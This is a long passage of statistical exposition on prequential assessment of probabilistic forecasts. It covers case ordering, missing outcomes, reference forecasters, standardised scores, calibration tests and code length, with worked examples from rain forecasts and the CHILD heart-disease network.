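Some data have no natural order, such as a survey of households on a single day. Spiegelhalter and colleagues point out that for a Bayesian system that learns from counts, the final total penalty is the same in any order. The path to that total and the standardised score still depend on the order. For a plug-in system, even the total can change. Suppose the values are 0, 0 and 3, the first forecast has mean 0, and each later forecast uses the average of the values so far as its mean. Leaving out the constant part of the normal penalty, the total is 4.5 in that order and 10.1 if the 3 comes first.

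Wilkerson and Smith suggest ordering the cases by some covariate, such as length of hospital stay. This can expose a fault that a random order would hide. Suppose a frozen model gives each of 200 patients a 0.2 chance of readmission. Ten of the 100 patients with short stays and 30 of the 100 with long stays are readmitted. The total penalty is 100.1, as the forecasts implied. But with the short stays first, the total after 100 patients is 36.2 instead of the expected 50.0, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations.

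The covariate must not reveal the outcome. Length of stay is suitable for forecasts of readmission, because the hospital knows it at discharge. It would be a poor choice for forecasts of death in hospital, because a death ends the stay, so a patient's place in the order would partly reflect the outcome.

An analyst who orders the cases after seeing the outcomes can usually find an order that makes the model look good or bad. If a sound model has a 5 percent chance of failing the check under any one order, an analyst who tries 20 orders with independent results has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. When no covariate stands out in advance as a way to order the cases, it is better to shuffle them once and keep that order, or to fix the number of shuffles beforehand and report every result.

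### Missing and late outcomes

When an outcome is missing, Spiegelhalter and colleagues add nothing to the total penalty, its expected value or its variance. For example, their data included lower-body oxygen reports for only 45 of the 168 babies, so the monitor for that variable uses only those 45.

Leaving cases out is harmless only if the reason for omitting them is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of infection without treatment. Doctors notice warning signs that the model does not use and give antibiotics to 40 patients, 20 of whom would otherwise have developed an infection. Of the 60 untreated patients, 10 develop one, or 17 percent. If only the untreated patients are scored, the model will wrongly appear to overestimate the risk. Giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones can correct this, but only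 if someone has recorded the signs the doctors acted on.

Late outcomes cause a different problem. *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) observes that the usual routine of testing on each case and then training on it assumes that the outcome is available before the next case. That paper instead evaluates its forecasts in a common chronological framework. For readmission within 30 days, a forecast made on 10 March cannot use the outcome of a patient discharged on 1 March unless that patient has already been readmitted.

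This exception can distort the record. A readmission is known on the day it happens, but the hospital must wait the full 30 days to know that a patient has not returned. If 100 patients go home on the same day and eight are back within ten days, a monitor that scores outcomes as they become known will have recorded eight readmissions and no successes by then. Waiting until the 30 days are over and scoring all 100 patients together avoids this distortion. However, the forecasts are then no longer strictly one step ahead, so the theory behind the standardised score does not automatically apply.

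### Batches and a warm-up period

Refitting a large model after every case may take too much computation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), a paper on neural networks, divides the data into exponentially growing blocks and forecasts each block with a model trained on the earlier ones. If the first block has one case and each later block is twice as long as the one before, ten blocks cover 1,023 cases.

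Forecasting in blocks increases the penalty if the forecaster treats every case in a block separately. Suppose it rains on eight days in a row. The counting forecaster, who says $(r+1)/(n+2)$, has a total penalty of 2.197 when updating daily. With two blocks of four days, the forecasts are 1/2 on each of the first four days and 5/6 on each of the last four, and the total is 3.502. A Bayesian forecaster can avoid this increase by giving a probability to the whole block. The probability of four wet days is 1/5 for the first block and 5/9 for the second, so the total is again 2.197. But a single score for a block cannot show where within it the forecasts went wrong.

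Uncertainty about the parameters matters more in a batch because it affects all the cases at once. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) fits models to hard-drive failures up to the end of one year and forecasts the counts for the next, by drive model, month and age. It scores a forecast that gives only an expected count as a Poisson distribution, and compares this with a full predictive distribution that includes uncertainty about the expected count. For example, the expected count might be 10, with the forecaster's uncertainty about it following a gamma distribution with standard deviation 5. If 10 drives fail, the penalty is 2.08 for the Poisson distribution and 2.72 for the wider one. If 30 fail, the penalties are 15.58 and 6.50.

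The earliest forecasts depend mostly on the prior, so the checker can set aside a *warm-up period* in which the model learns but its penalties don't count. With a warm-up of 50 operations in the surgeon's example, the learning model's total penalty would exceed that of a constant forecast of 0.5 by 0.4 instead of 3.2. A warm-up is reasonable for testing whether the model can learn, but it discards most of the evidence about the surgeon's prior. The checker also needs to fix its length in advance, since they could otherwise end it just after a run of bad forecasts.

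### The reference forecaster

Almost any model can beat a sufficiently bad rival, so the reference forecaster should match the question.

| Question | Reference forecaster |
|---|---|
| Does the model distinguish between cases? | The overall frequency so far |
| Does the expert's prior help? | The same model with a weak standard prior |
| Is a complicated structure worth having? | A simpler model that learns from the same data |
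| Has the process changed? | The old model, frozen |

Spiegelhalter and colleagues judge an expert's prior against a reference prior with a total count of 1, divided equally among the categories. With six diseases, each starts with a probability of 1/6. After the first baby, the forecast probability of that baby's disease rises to (1/6 + 1)/2 = 0.583, so the reference forecasts respond very quickly to data.

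*Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* compares an adaptive forecaster against a fixed model of the process before any change. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) compares an existing forecaster with a version that applies a correction specified in advance. The evidence for the correction is the corrected version's cumulative advantage in logarithmic score.

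The reference, or at least the rule that produces it, must also be fixed beforehand. Otherwise it could benefit from hindsight, like the constant rain forecast of 3/4 that came from the same four days it was scored on. Both forecasters should have the same information, unless the purpose is to measure the value of extra information. Their totals should cover the same cases.

### Comparison with cross-validation

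In prequential assessment, unlike cross-validation, no two outcomes are used to forecast each other. Dawid notes that this holds even when the data have no natural order.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which forecasts each outcome from all the others, shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the counting forecaster uses it on $n$ days, of which $S$ are wet. The forecast is $S/(n+1)$ for each wet day and $(S+1)/(n+1)$ for each dry day, so the forecast of rain is always lower on the wet days. The differences between outcomes and forecasts add up to

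$$\frac{2S-n}{n+1},$$

which lies between −1 and 1 whatever the weather does. With 1,000 days and a chance of rain of about 1/2, a sum of uncorrelated errors would typically vary by about 16 either way. A calibration test based on the sum of errors therefore has almost no chance of detecting a fault.

Suppose 500 dry days are followed by 500 wet days. With leave-one-out forecasts, the errors add up to exactly zero. With prequential forecasts, they add up to about 341, more than 30 standard deviations from zero, because the forecaster gives rain a low probability when the wet days begin and raises it slowly.

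Cross-validation does not need the data to be in order, and each forecast draws on most of the data, so the result describes a trained model. A prequential total also includes the early forecasts, which were based on very little data. Cross-validation is therefore often better for estimating how well a finished model will do on similar cases, while prequential assessment is better for checking how well the forecasts tracked events as they happened.

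### Fitting and choosing models with the running score

The same running score can also help to fit a model. Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, do this for *simulator models*, which can generate possible outcomes but often give no computable probability for the one that occurs. They weight each parameter value $\theta$ by

$$\pi(\theta)\exp(-\gamma L_T(\theta)),$$

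where $\pi$ is the prior, $L_T(\theta)$ is the total penalty over $T$ steps, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the data count. With the logarithmic score and $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For simulators they use the energy score instead, which is twice the average distance between the simulated values and the outcome, minus the average distance between pairs of simulated values.

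Under certain conditions, these weights concentrate on the parameters that give the best one-step-ahead forecasts for the observed run, even if the model is wrong. In an example that Sinha Roy and colleagues take from Skouras and Dawid, each outcome is fresh noise plus a number drawn once, at random, from a distribution with mean zero. The best constant forecast over all possible runs is zero. But if the number is 2 in this run, the best forecast is 2, and the running average of the outcomes settles there.

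The team tested the method on three problems, updating the weights in batches of 10, 100 and 362 observations. The first was a simple time series for which the model was correct. The second was Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, which they forecast with a neural network of 4,442 parameters. The network's forecasts were at first worse than those of an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method, but eventually became better. The filter used a simplified model that was wrong for these data, which favoured the network. In the third test, the team trained a network on European weather from 1979 to 1998 to forecast one day ahead from the previous three days. Its accuracy and calibration on data from 1999 to 2002 improved as it was trained on more years. The theoretical guarantees do not strictly cover these results, because the sampling method is approximate and the team did not verify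 the conditions for neural networks.

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) use the running score to choose training settings for language models when examples are scarce. The model answers each new example before training on it, and they choose the settings with the best running score, so no examples have to be held back for this choice. They tried 15 combinations of learning rate and number of training passes on 23 reasoning tasks, usually with 150 training examples per task, and used another 100 per task only to report results. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model on single examples, with a version that also puts earlier examples in the prompt. The table gives the average test accuracy of a model with 9 billion parameters, with an uncertainty of about 2 points.

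| Training order and choice of settings | Fine-tuning only | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential, settings chosen for each task | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| Prequential, same settings for all tasks | 60.2% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary shuffled training, same settings for all tasks | 68.1% | 78.7% |

With the same settings for all tasks, training in prequential order lowered the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by about 8 points, and choosing settings for each task recovered them. This is a strong result for choosing settings prequentially, because the team picked the shared settings by test accuracy, which nobody could do in practice. When the prompt included examples, choosing settings for each task made little difference. With only 30 training examples, it raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning only from 49.8 to 52.8 percent.

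Bornschein and colleagues warn against comparing the running score directly with accuracy on held-out data, because the running score includes answers the model gave after seeing only a few examples. They used the running score to rank the settings and measured the final accuracy separately.

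## Scoring each outcome and standardising the total

A checker can compare the counting forecaster's total penalty of 2.996 with the total its own forecasts implied or with a reference forecaster's total. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call these the absolute and the relative approach. Both use the same penalties, but they can lead to opposite conclusions on the same data.

### The penalty a forecast implies

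Suppose the forecast at step $i$ gives probability $p_i(k)$ to category $k$, and category $y_i$ then occurs. The penalty is

$$S_i = -\ln p_i(y_i).$$

Anyone who accepts the forecast also knows what penalty to expect from it, because the penalty will be $-\ln p_i(k)$ with probability $p_i(k)$. Its expected value and variance are therefore

$$E_i = -\sum_k p_i(k)\ln p_i(k), \qquad V_i = \sum_k p_i(k)\,[\ln p_i(k)]^2 - E_i^2,$$

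and the standardised score is

$$Z = \frac{\sum S_i - \sum E_i}{\sqrt{\sum V_i}}.$$

A category with a forecast probability of zero adds nothing to $E_i$ or $V_i$. For the four days of weather, the calculation goes like this:

| Day | Forecast of rain | Outcome | $S$ | $E$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | rain | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | rain | 0.405 | 0.637 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 3/4 | dry | 1.386 | 0.562 | 0.226 |
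| 4 | 3/5 | rain | 0.511 | 0.673 | 0.039 |
| Total | | | 2.996 | 2.565 | 0.373 |

The total penalty is 0.431 above its expected value, and its standard deviation is the square root of 0.373, or 0.610, so Z is 0.71, which is unremarkable. The first day adds nothing to the variance because the penalty for a forecast of 1/2 is 0.693 whether it rains or not.

### Reading the sign and the size

A positive Z means the outcomes were more surprising than the forecasts implied, and a negative Z means they were less surprising, usually because the forecasts were too cautious. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 days. The expected total is 61.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If 60 days are wet, the total is 69.6 and Z is 2.18. If 80 are wet, the total is 52.6 and Z is −2.18. The second total is lower, but the forecasts were still wrong, and a forecast of 0.8 every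 day would have given a total of 50.0. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found many negative scores in their heart-disease network and concluded that the expert's probabilities were, if anything, rather conservative.

How large a Z should worry the checker depends on how Z behaves when the forecasts are right. In that case each difference $S_i - E_i$ has expected value zero given everything that came before, which makes the running sum of differences a *martingale*. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid proved in 1993 that a whole family of such sums comes close to a standard normal distribution in a long run. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, restate the result for yes-or-no outcomes. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let $p_i$ be its forecast probability, and choose a weight $w_i$ from what is known before the outcome. Then, under certain conditions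 on the weights,

$$\frac{\sum w_i (y_i - p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

is approximately standard normal if the events come from the joint distribution behind the forecasts, whichever distribution that is.

The normal approximation requires the total variance, the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$, to keep growing, which a large number of steps does not guarantee. Dawid and Vovk suggest fixing a large number $B$ and waiting until the sum exceeds it. With $B = 25$, this takes just over 100 steps if every forecast is 0.5, but more than 2,500 if every forecast is 0.01. If the forecasts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never reaches $B$ because it stays below 1. The approximation can be badly wrong when there are few outcomes or when most forecasts are close to 0 or 1.

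Wilkerson and Smith give the usual rule of thumb, which is to view any model with Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 with suspicion. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2021), which gives instructions for software that computes these monitors, uses the same threshold. A sound forecaster has about a 5 percent chance of crossing it in a single check at a time fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every outcome needs different limits. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2023) notes that classical calibration tests in general require the time of the check to be fixed in advance.

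### Babies with birth asphyxia

At Great Ormond Street, a junior doctor has to make a preliminary diagnosis from the referring hospital's telephone report. On 400 earlier cases, a simple algorithm had been right 76 percent of the time, against 64 percent for the Great Ormond Street doctor and 45 percent for the referring paediatrician, but it worked poorly when data were missing or observers differed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore built the heart-disease network, CHILD. It covers six diseases that make babies particularly "blue", and an expert supplied 230 separate numbers for its probability tables. The 168 babies in the data came to Great Ormond Street in 1988 and 1989.

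One row of these tables gives the probability of each disease for a baby with birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. There were 31 such babies.

| Disease | Expert's estimate | Prior count | Expected babies | Observed babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent foetal circulation | 0.20 | 0.85 | 6.20 | 19 |
| Transposition of the great arteries | 0.30 | 1.28 | 9.30 | 3 |
| Tetralogy of Fallot | 0.25 | 1.06 | 7.75 | 1 |
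| Pulmonary atresia with intact ventricular septum | 0.15 | 0.64 | 4.65 | 2 |
| Obstructed total anomalous pulmonary venous connection (TAPVD) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Lung disease | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 6 |

By the time the first of these babies arrived, indirect evidence from earlier cases had shifted the forecast slightly, to 0.196, 0.295, 0.263, 0.147, 0.049 and 0.049 in the order of the table. These probabilities give an expected penalty of 1.609 and a variance of 0.272. The baby had persistent foetal circulation, so the penalty was −ln 0.196, which the team gives as 1.628. This is almost equal to the expected penalty, so Z was only 0.035.

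The team reports that the second baby had TAPVD, with a penalty of 3.281, which corresponds to a forecast probability of just under 0.04. The score for both babies together rose to 2.25. As a rough check, adding the first baby to the prior counts gives an expected penalty of about 1.55 and a variance of about 0.36 for the second forecast. The two penalties then exceed their expected total by about 1.75, with a standard deviation of 0.79, so Z is about 2.2.

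The final counts include no baby with TAPVD, so the paper contradicts itself here. The second baby may well have had lung disease instead. The expert gave both diagnoses the same probability, so the penalty would be the same.

A score of 2.25 would normally arouse suspicion, but this one is based on two babies and came almost entirely from one of them. The score eventually settled around zero when the team let the model learn by updating its counts, but it kept rising when they held the probabilities at the expert's estimates. On the final counts, the fixed estimates give a total penalty of 57.3, compared with an expected 50.0, and a Z of about 2.5.

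### Comparing the expert with a reference

For the relative approach, Spiegelhalter and colleagues scored the same 31 babies with their reference prior, which has a count of 1/6 for each disease. The reference forecasts did better at first, but by the end their total penalty was 43.8, compared with 42.8 for the expert's prior with learning. The difference of 1.0 is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so the data were $e^{1.0}$, or 2.7, times as probable under the expert's prior as under the reference prior. This is weak support. By a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, evidence is decisive when the Bayes factor exceeds 100.

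The team also tested the expert's prior on all 31 babies at once. The usual chi-squared statistic is the sum, over diseases, of the squared difference between the observed and expected numbers of babies, divided by the expected number. It was 52.4 on 5 degrees of freedom. If the expert had been certain of the estimates, the probability of a value that high would be less than one in a billion.

But the expert was not certain. A Dirichlet prior with a total count of $\alpha$ allows the true frequencies to differ from the estimates, which multiplies the variance of each count by $(\alpha+n)/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha = 4.25$ and $n = 31$, this factor is 6.7. Dividing 52.4 by 6.7 gives 7.8, with a significance level of 0.17. The paper prints the statistic as 8.07, but its counts give 7.8, which also matches its significance level. Spiegelhalter and colleagues interpret this as slight evidence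 against the expert's prior, whereas the Bayes factor slightly favours it.

### Why the two standards can disagree

The team calls this contrast an example of *Lindley's paradox*. A significance test measures how unusual the data are under one set of forecasts, while a Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two sets. Data can be unusual under the forecasts in use but even less probable under the reference.

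The effect is easier to see in a long run. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 on each of 10,000 days, and 2,080 are wet. The expected number is 2,000 with a standard deviation of 40, so Z is 2.0 and the two-sided significance level is just below 0.05. Yet the data are about 13.6 times as probable under the constant forecast as under the counting forecaster, used here as the reference. The counting forecaster had to learn that the chance was near 0.2, and its early forecasts lowered the probability it gave the data by a larger factor than the small error in the constant forecast did.

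The answer also depends on which rival forecast the checker chooses. A forecast of 0.208, announced in advance, would have beaten the constant forecast of 0.2 by a factor of about 7. The Bayes factor of 2.7 for the babies likewise depends on the reference prior used.

A relative comparison has the opposite weakness too, since the better of two forecasters may still be bad. *Computational aspects of DNA mixture analysis* (2013) discusses a case where this matters. In a mixed DNA trace, each genetic variant, or allele, may or may not show a measurable peak. Two of the contributors were not in dispute, and the third was a known suspect under the prosecution's hypothesis and an unknown person under the defence's. The likelihood ratio favoured the prosecution by more than a trillion to one. The paper argues that an analyst should also show that neither hypothesis is an implausible explanation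 of the trace.

The paper uses a prequential monitor, which takes the alleles in an arbitrary order and forecasts whether each will show a peak, given the peaks so far. The plot shows the running penalty minus its expected value, with upper limits at 1.64 and 2.33 standard deviations for the 95 and 99 percent levels. Under the defence hypothesis, the line crossed the limits towards the end. The paper suggests examining the upward jumps to see whether they come from rare alleles or recording errors. However, the analysts had estimated the parameters from the same trace, which would tend to make both hypotheses look better than they should.

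### The blind spot at one half

For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference between the penalty and its expected value has a simple form. The penalty is $-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$, and its expected value has $p$ in place of $y$. Subtracting gives

$$S - E = -(y-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad V = p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]^2.$$

Z is therefore a weighted sum of forecast errors, like the sum in the 1993 theorem. Each error has weight $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 4.6 at a forecast of 0.01, 1.39 at 0.2, zero at 0.5 and −1.39 at 0.8.

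Forecasts of 0.5 contribute nothing to Z because their weight is zero. If someone forecasts a 0.5 probability of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on all of them, the total penalty is 69.3, exactly its expected value. The numerator and denominator of Z are both zero, so Z is undefined.

The change of sign causes a second problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 probability of rain on 100 days and 0.8 on another 100, but it rains on only 10 of the first 100 days and 70 of the second. The extra dry days make the total penalty 13.9 lower than expected in the first group and 13.9 higher in the second, so Z is zero even though every forecast is 0.1 too high.

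Something similar happened with the birth-asphyxia data. The expert's worst error was on persistent foetal circulation, which he or she estimated at 20 percent but 61 percent of the babies had. The penalty for an outcome with probability 0.20 is 1.609, which is almost equal to the expected penalty of 1.614 under the expert's estimates. With the estimates fixed, the 19 babies with the condition therefore changed the total excess penalty by less than 0.1. Nearly all of the excess came from the six babies with lung disease. This is why Z was only 2.5 when the unadjusted chi-squared statistic was so extreme.

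Other proper scores have blind spots as well. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use the fact that any proper score for a yes-or-no outcome has the form

$$H(p) + (y-p)H'(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the expected penalty if the forecast is right and $H'(p)$ is its slope. The blind spot lies where the slope is zero, since the penalty there is the same for both outcomes. The logarithmic score and the Brier score both have it at 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several scores with blind spots in different places.

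### Other weights for the same errors

The simplest remedy is to give every error the same weight. The result is the plain calibration statistic,

$$\frac{\sum (y_i - p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

For the 200 forecasts that were all too high, the calibration statistic is −20 divided by the square root of 32, or −3.54. But this statistic has a weakness too, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If it rains on 30 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.2 and on 70 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.8, the errors are +10 and −10, so the calibration statistic is zero, while the logarithmic Z is 3.54.

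A regression that David Cox proposed in 1958 shows how the two statistics complement each other. It relates the true chance of the event, $q$, to the forecast by

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Perfect forecasts have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) explains that a positive $a$ means the forecasts are too low on average, and a $b$ below 1 means they are too extreme. At the perfect values, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $a$ is the sum of $y_i-p_i$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is the sum of $(y_i-p_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. The calibration statistic therefore tests the overall level of the forecasts, and the logarithmic Z tests their spread.

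Both tests can miss a curved pattern of errors. Dawid and Vovk describe a broader check, which divides the steps into separate groups by a rule that uses only past information and the current forecast. The checker calculates the calibration statistic for each group and adds the squares. If the forecasts are right, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group. The table shows the results of all three checks on 300 days, with 100 days each at forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For three groups, the 5 percent threshold for the sum of squares is 7.8.

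| Frequency of rain at forecasts of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Fault | Logarithmic Z | Calibration statistic | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | too high | 0 | −3.97 | 16.5 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | too extreme | 3.54 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | too cautious | −3.54 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | curved | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |

The sum of squares detects all four faults, but it needs enough days in each group for the normal approximation to hold. It also has less power than a single statistic designed for the fault that is present.

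David Spiegelhalter proposed a test based on the Brier score in 1986. The total Brier score splits into two parts,

$$\sum (y_i-p_i)^2 = \sum (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i) + \sum p_i(1-p_i).$$

If the forecasts are right, the last sum is the expected score and the other sum has expected value zero. Dividing that other sum by the square root of $\sum(1-2p_i)^2p_i(1-p_i)$ gives the test statistic. The square root is missing from the final expression in calzone's documentation, *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*. Because the Brier score includes the last sum, a low score alone does not show good calibration, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) warns.

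Like the logarithmic version, the Brier version gives no weight to forecasts of 0.5, and equal excesses of events at 0.2 and 0.8 cancel. The main difference is that the Brier version gives relatively less weight to extreme forecasts. Lowering the forecast from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the Brier weight from 0.60 to 0.98, but the logarithmic weight from 1.39 to 4.60. Suppose there are 100 forecasts at each value, with 20 events at 0.2, as expected, and four at 0.01 instead of one. The logarithmic Z is then 1.92, the Brier version 1.13 and the calibration statistic 0.73. The logarithmic version is therefore the most sensitive of the three to unexpected rare events, and a single recording error can distort it the most.

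The weights can also come from a rival forecaster. Lai and colleagues mention a test of this kind by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid, in which the rival must have no more information than the forecaster being tested. One natural weight is the difference between the two forecasts. Forecaster A from the first section, who said 0.3 every day, was perfectly calibrated, so the statistics based on A's forecasts alone are zero. But on the 20 days when forecaster B said 0.9, there were 12 more wet days than A's forecasts implied, and on the 80 days when B said 0.15, there were 12 fewer. Weighting A's errors by B's forecast minus A's gives 0.6 × 12 + (−0.15) × (−12) = 9.0. The standard deviation is 1.37, so the statistic is 6.5 and A clearly fails the test, provided B had no more information than A.

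### Continuous outcomes

When outcomes are measurements, such as temperatures, the forecast is a continuous distribution. Dawid recommends checking it with the *probability integral transform*, which replaces each outcome $x_i$ with

$$u_i = F_i(x_i),$$

the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 15°C and standard deviation 2°C, and the temperature turns out to be 18°C, then $u$ is 0.933. When the forecasts are right, the values of $u$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever joint distribution the forecasts came from. The checker can plot them as a histogram or apply a standard test of uniformity such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Values that pile up near 0 and 1 mean that the forecast distributions are too narrow, and values that pile up in the middle mean that they are too wide. A separate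 test for independence can reveal errors that persist from one day to the next. For counts, the distribution function has jumps, and the checker has to fill them in at random to get evenly spread values.

The transform can show faults that the logarithmic Z misses. For normal forecasts, let $z_i$ be the forecast error divided by the forecast standard deviation. The penalty then exceeds its expected value by $(z_i^2-1)/2$, with variance 1/2, so

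$$Z = \frac{\sum z_i^2 - n}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

Z depends only on the average squared error. Suppose the forecast is always 15°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, while temperatures really have a mean of 16.2°C and a standard deviation of 1.6°C. The forecasts are too low and too wide, but the average of $z^2$ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so Z stays near zero. The average of $u$, however, is 0.68 instead of 0.5, a gap of about six standard deviations over 100 days.

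### Small errors in long runs

Lai and colleagues object to testing whether forecasts are perfect, which they consider an unrealistic benchmark. No forecaster is perfect, so a long enough run will almost always produce a significant result, which conveys little about how good the forecasts are. They criticise Spiegelhalter's 1986 test on these grounds and also for assuming that the forecasts are independent. They think the 1993 approach of Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid avoids both problems.

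The standardised total avoids the assumption of independence, but over long runs it still seems to become extreme because of errors too small to matter. Suppose the forecast is always 0.70 and the true chance is 0.71. After 100,000 forecasts, the expected value of the logarithmic Z is about −6.9, far beyond any usual threshold. Yet the error adds only 0.00024 to the average penalty, and hardly any decision would depend on such a small difference.

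Lai and colleagues prefer to estimate how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, or how much better one set is than another, with a confidence interval. Their example uses US National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. Forecasts made one day ahead had an average Brier score of 0.125. Forecasts made two days ahead were worse by 0.021, with a 95 percent interval of 0.011 to 0.031. Five-day forecasts were worse than four-day forecasts by 0.010, but the interval for that difference includes zero. The true variance $p(1-p)$ is unknown, so the calculation uses its highest possible value, 1/4, which makes the intervals wider.

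With thousands of outcomes, even a small fault can push Z past the threshold, so a checker should also report the average excess penalty or the gap from a reference forecaster. With a few dozen outcomes, the usual danger is that a serious fault leaves Z well below the threshold.

### How the order of the cases affects Z

Suppose the counting forecaster sees two wet days and one dry day. The order of those days can change Z without changing the total penalty.

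| Order | Forecasts of rain | Total $S$ | Total $E$ | Total $V$ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet, wet, dry | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 2.485 | 1.892 | 0.333 | 1.03 |
| wet, dry, wet | 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 2.485 | 2.023 | 0.107 | 1.41 |
| dry, wet, wet | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 2.485 | 2.023 | 0.107 | 1.41 |

The probabilities given to the three outcomes multiply to 1/12 in every order, so the total penalty is always −ln(1/12) = 2.485. The expected penalty and the variance depend on the forecasts made along the way. In the first order, two wet days push the forecast up to 3/4 before the dry day arrives. A forecast of 3/4 has a lower expected penalty than one of 1/2 but a much higher variance, and the variance has the larger effect on the standardised total.

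With only three outcomes, neither 1.03 nor 1.41 means much. The relative comparison has an advantage when the cases have no natural order, because the difference in total penalty between two Bayesian models that learn from counts does not depend on the order in which the checker arranges them. The sequential result is therefore also the result for the whole batch.

### The total penalty as a probability and as a code length

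The total is the same in any order because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole data set before seeing any of it. With prior counts $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ that add up to $\alpha$, and $n_k$ outcomes in category $k$ out of $n$, this probability is

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+n)}\prod_{k=1}^K\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_k+n_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For the counting forecaster with two wet days and one dry, it is 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12. Statisticians call this probability the *marginal likelihood*. It averages the probability of the data over the prior for the unknown parameters, so a model gets no credit for parameter values that fit well only in hindsight. The total penalty of a Bayesian forecaster is therefore minus the log marginal likelihood, and the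 formula gives it directly from the counts, without going through the cases one by one. A checker can use it to verify that the sequential calculation is correct.

The total penalty also measures approximately how much space the outcomes would take up if compressed using the predicted probabilities. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more likely outcomes. An outcome with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one with probability 1/8 takes three. Dividing a penalty by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts it to bits.

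*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a code works with a model that learns. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of the model. The sender encodes the first outcome with the model's forecast, the receiver decodes it with the same forecast, and both update their copies in the same way before the next outcome. The sender never has to transmit the model, and the length of the whole message is the total penalty.

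For the 31 babies with birth asphyxia, the message is 61.7 bits long with the expert's prior and learning, and 63.2 bits long with the reference prior. A code that treats the six diseases as equally likely for every baby needs 80.1 bits. The expert's knowledge shortened the message by only about 1.5 bits compared with the reference prior, while learning from the cases shortened it by much more.

Donoway and colleagues use the code length to measure how much a language model learns from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They add up the penalties on the training examples, each scored before the model trains on it, and subtract the total penalty that the finished model would incur on the same number of new examples. The difference is the predictive information that the model has gained. For a neural network, unlike a Bayesian system that learns from counts, the total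 over the training examples depends on their order, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every model in a comparison or averaging over several orders.

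## Finding the badly fitting part of a Bayesian network

A standardised score for a whole network can show that something is wrong, but not where. The tables of CHILD, the heart-disease network, have 114 rows of probabilities, and the expert could have misjudged any of them. Some of the arrows could be wrong too. Monitoring each variable and each row separately narrows the search.

### How the penalty of a case splits

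A Bayesian network gives a complete case a probability that is the product of one number per variable, taken from the row of that variable's table that matches its parents. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln p(\text{case}) = \sum_v -\ln p(v \mid \text{parents of } v).$$

In the CHILD network, disease is the parent of LVH (thickening of the heart muscle), and LVH is the parent of LVH report. This example leaves out birth asphyxia, the parent of disease. CHILD initially gives pulmonary atresia a probability of about 0.22. Suppose a baby has pulmonary atresia and LVH, but the referring hospital reports no LVH.

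| Variable | Value of its parent | Probability given to what happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | – | 0.22 | 1.514 |
| LVH | pulmonary atresia | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| LVH report | LVH present | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Whole case | | 0.0198 | 3.922 |

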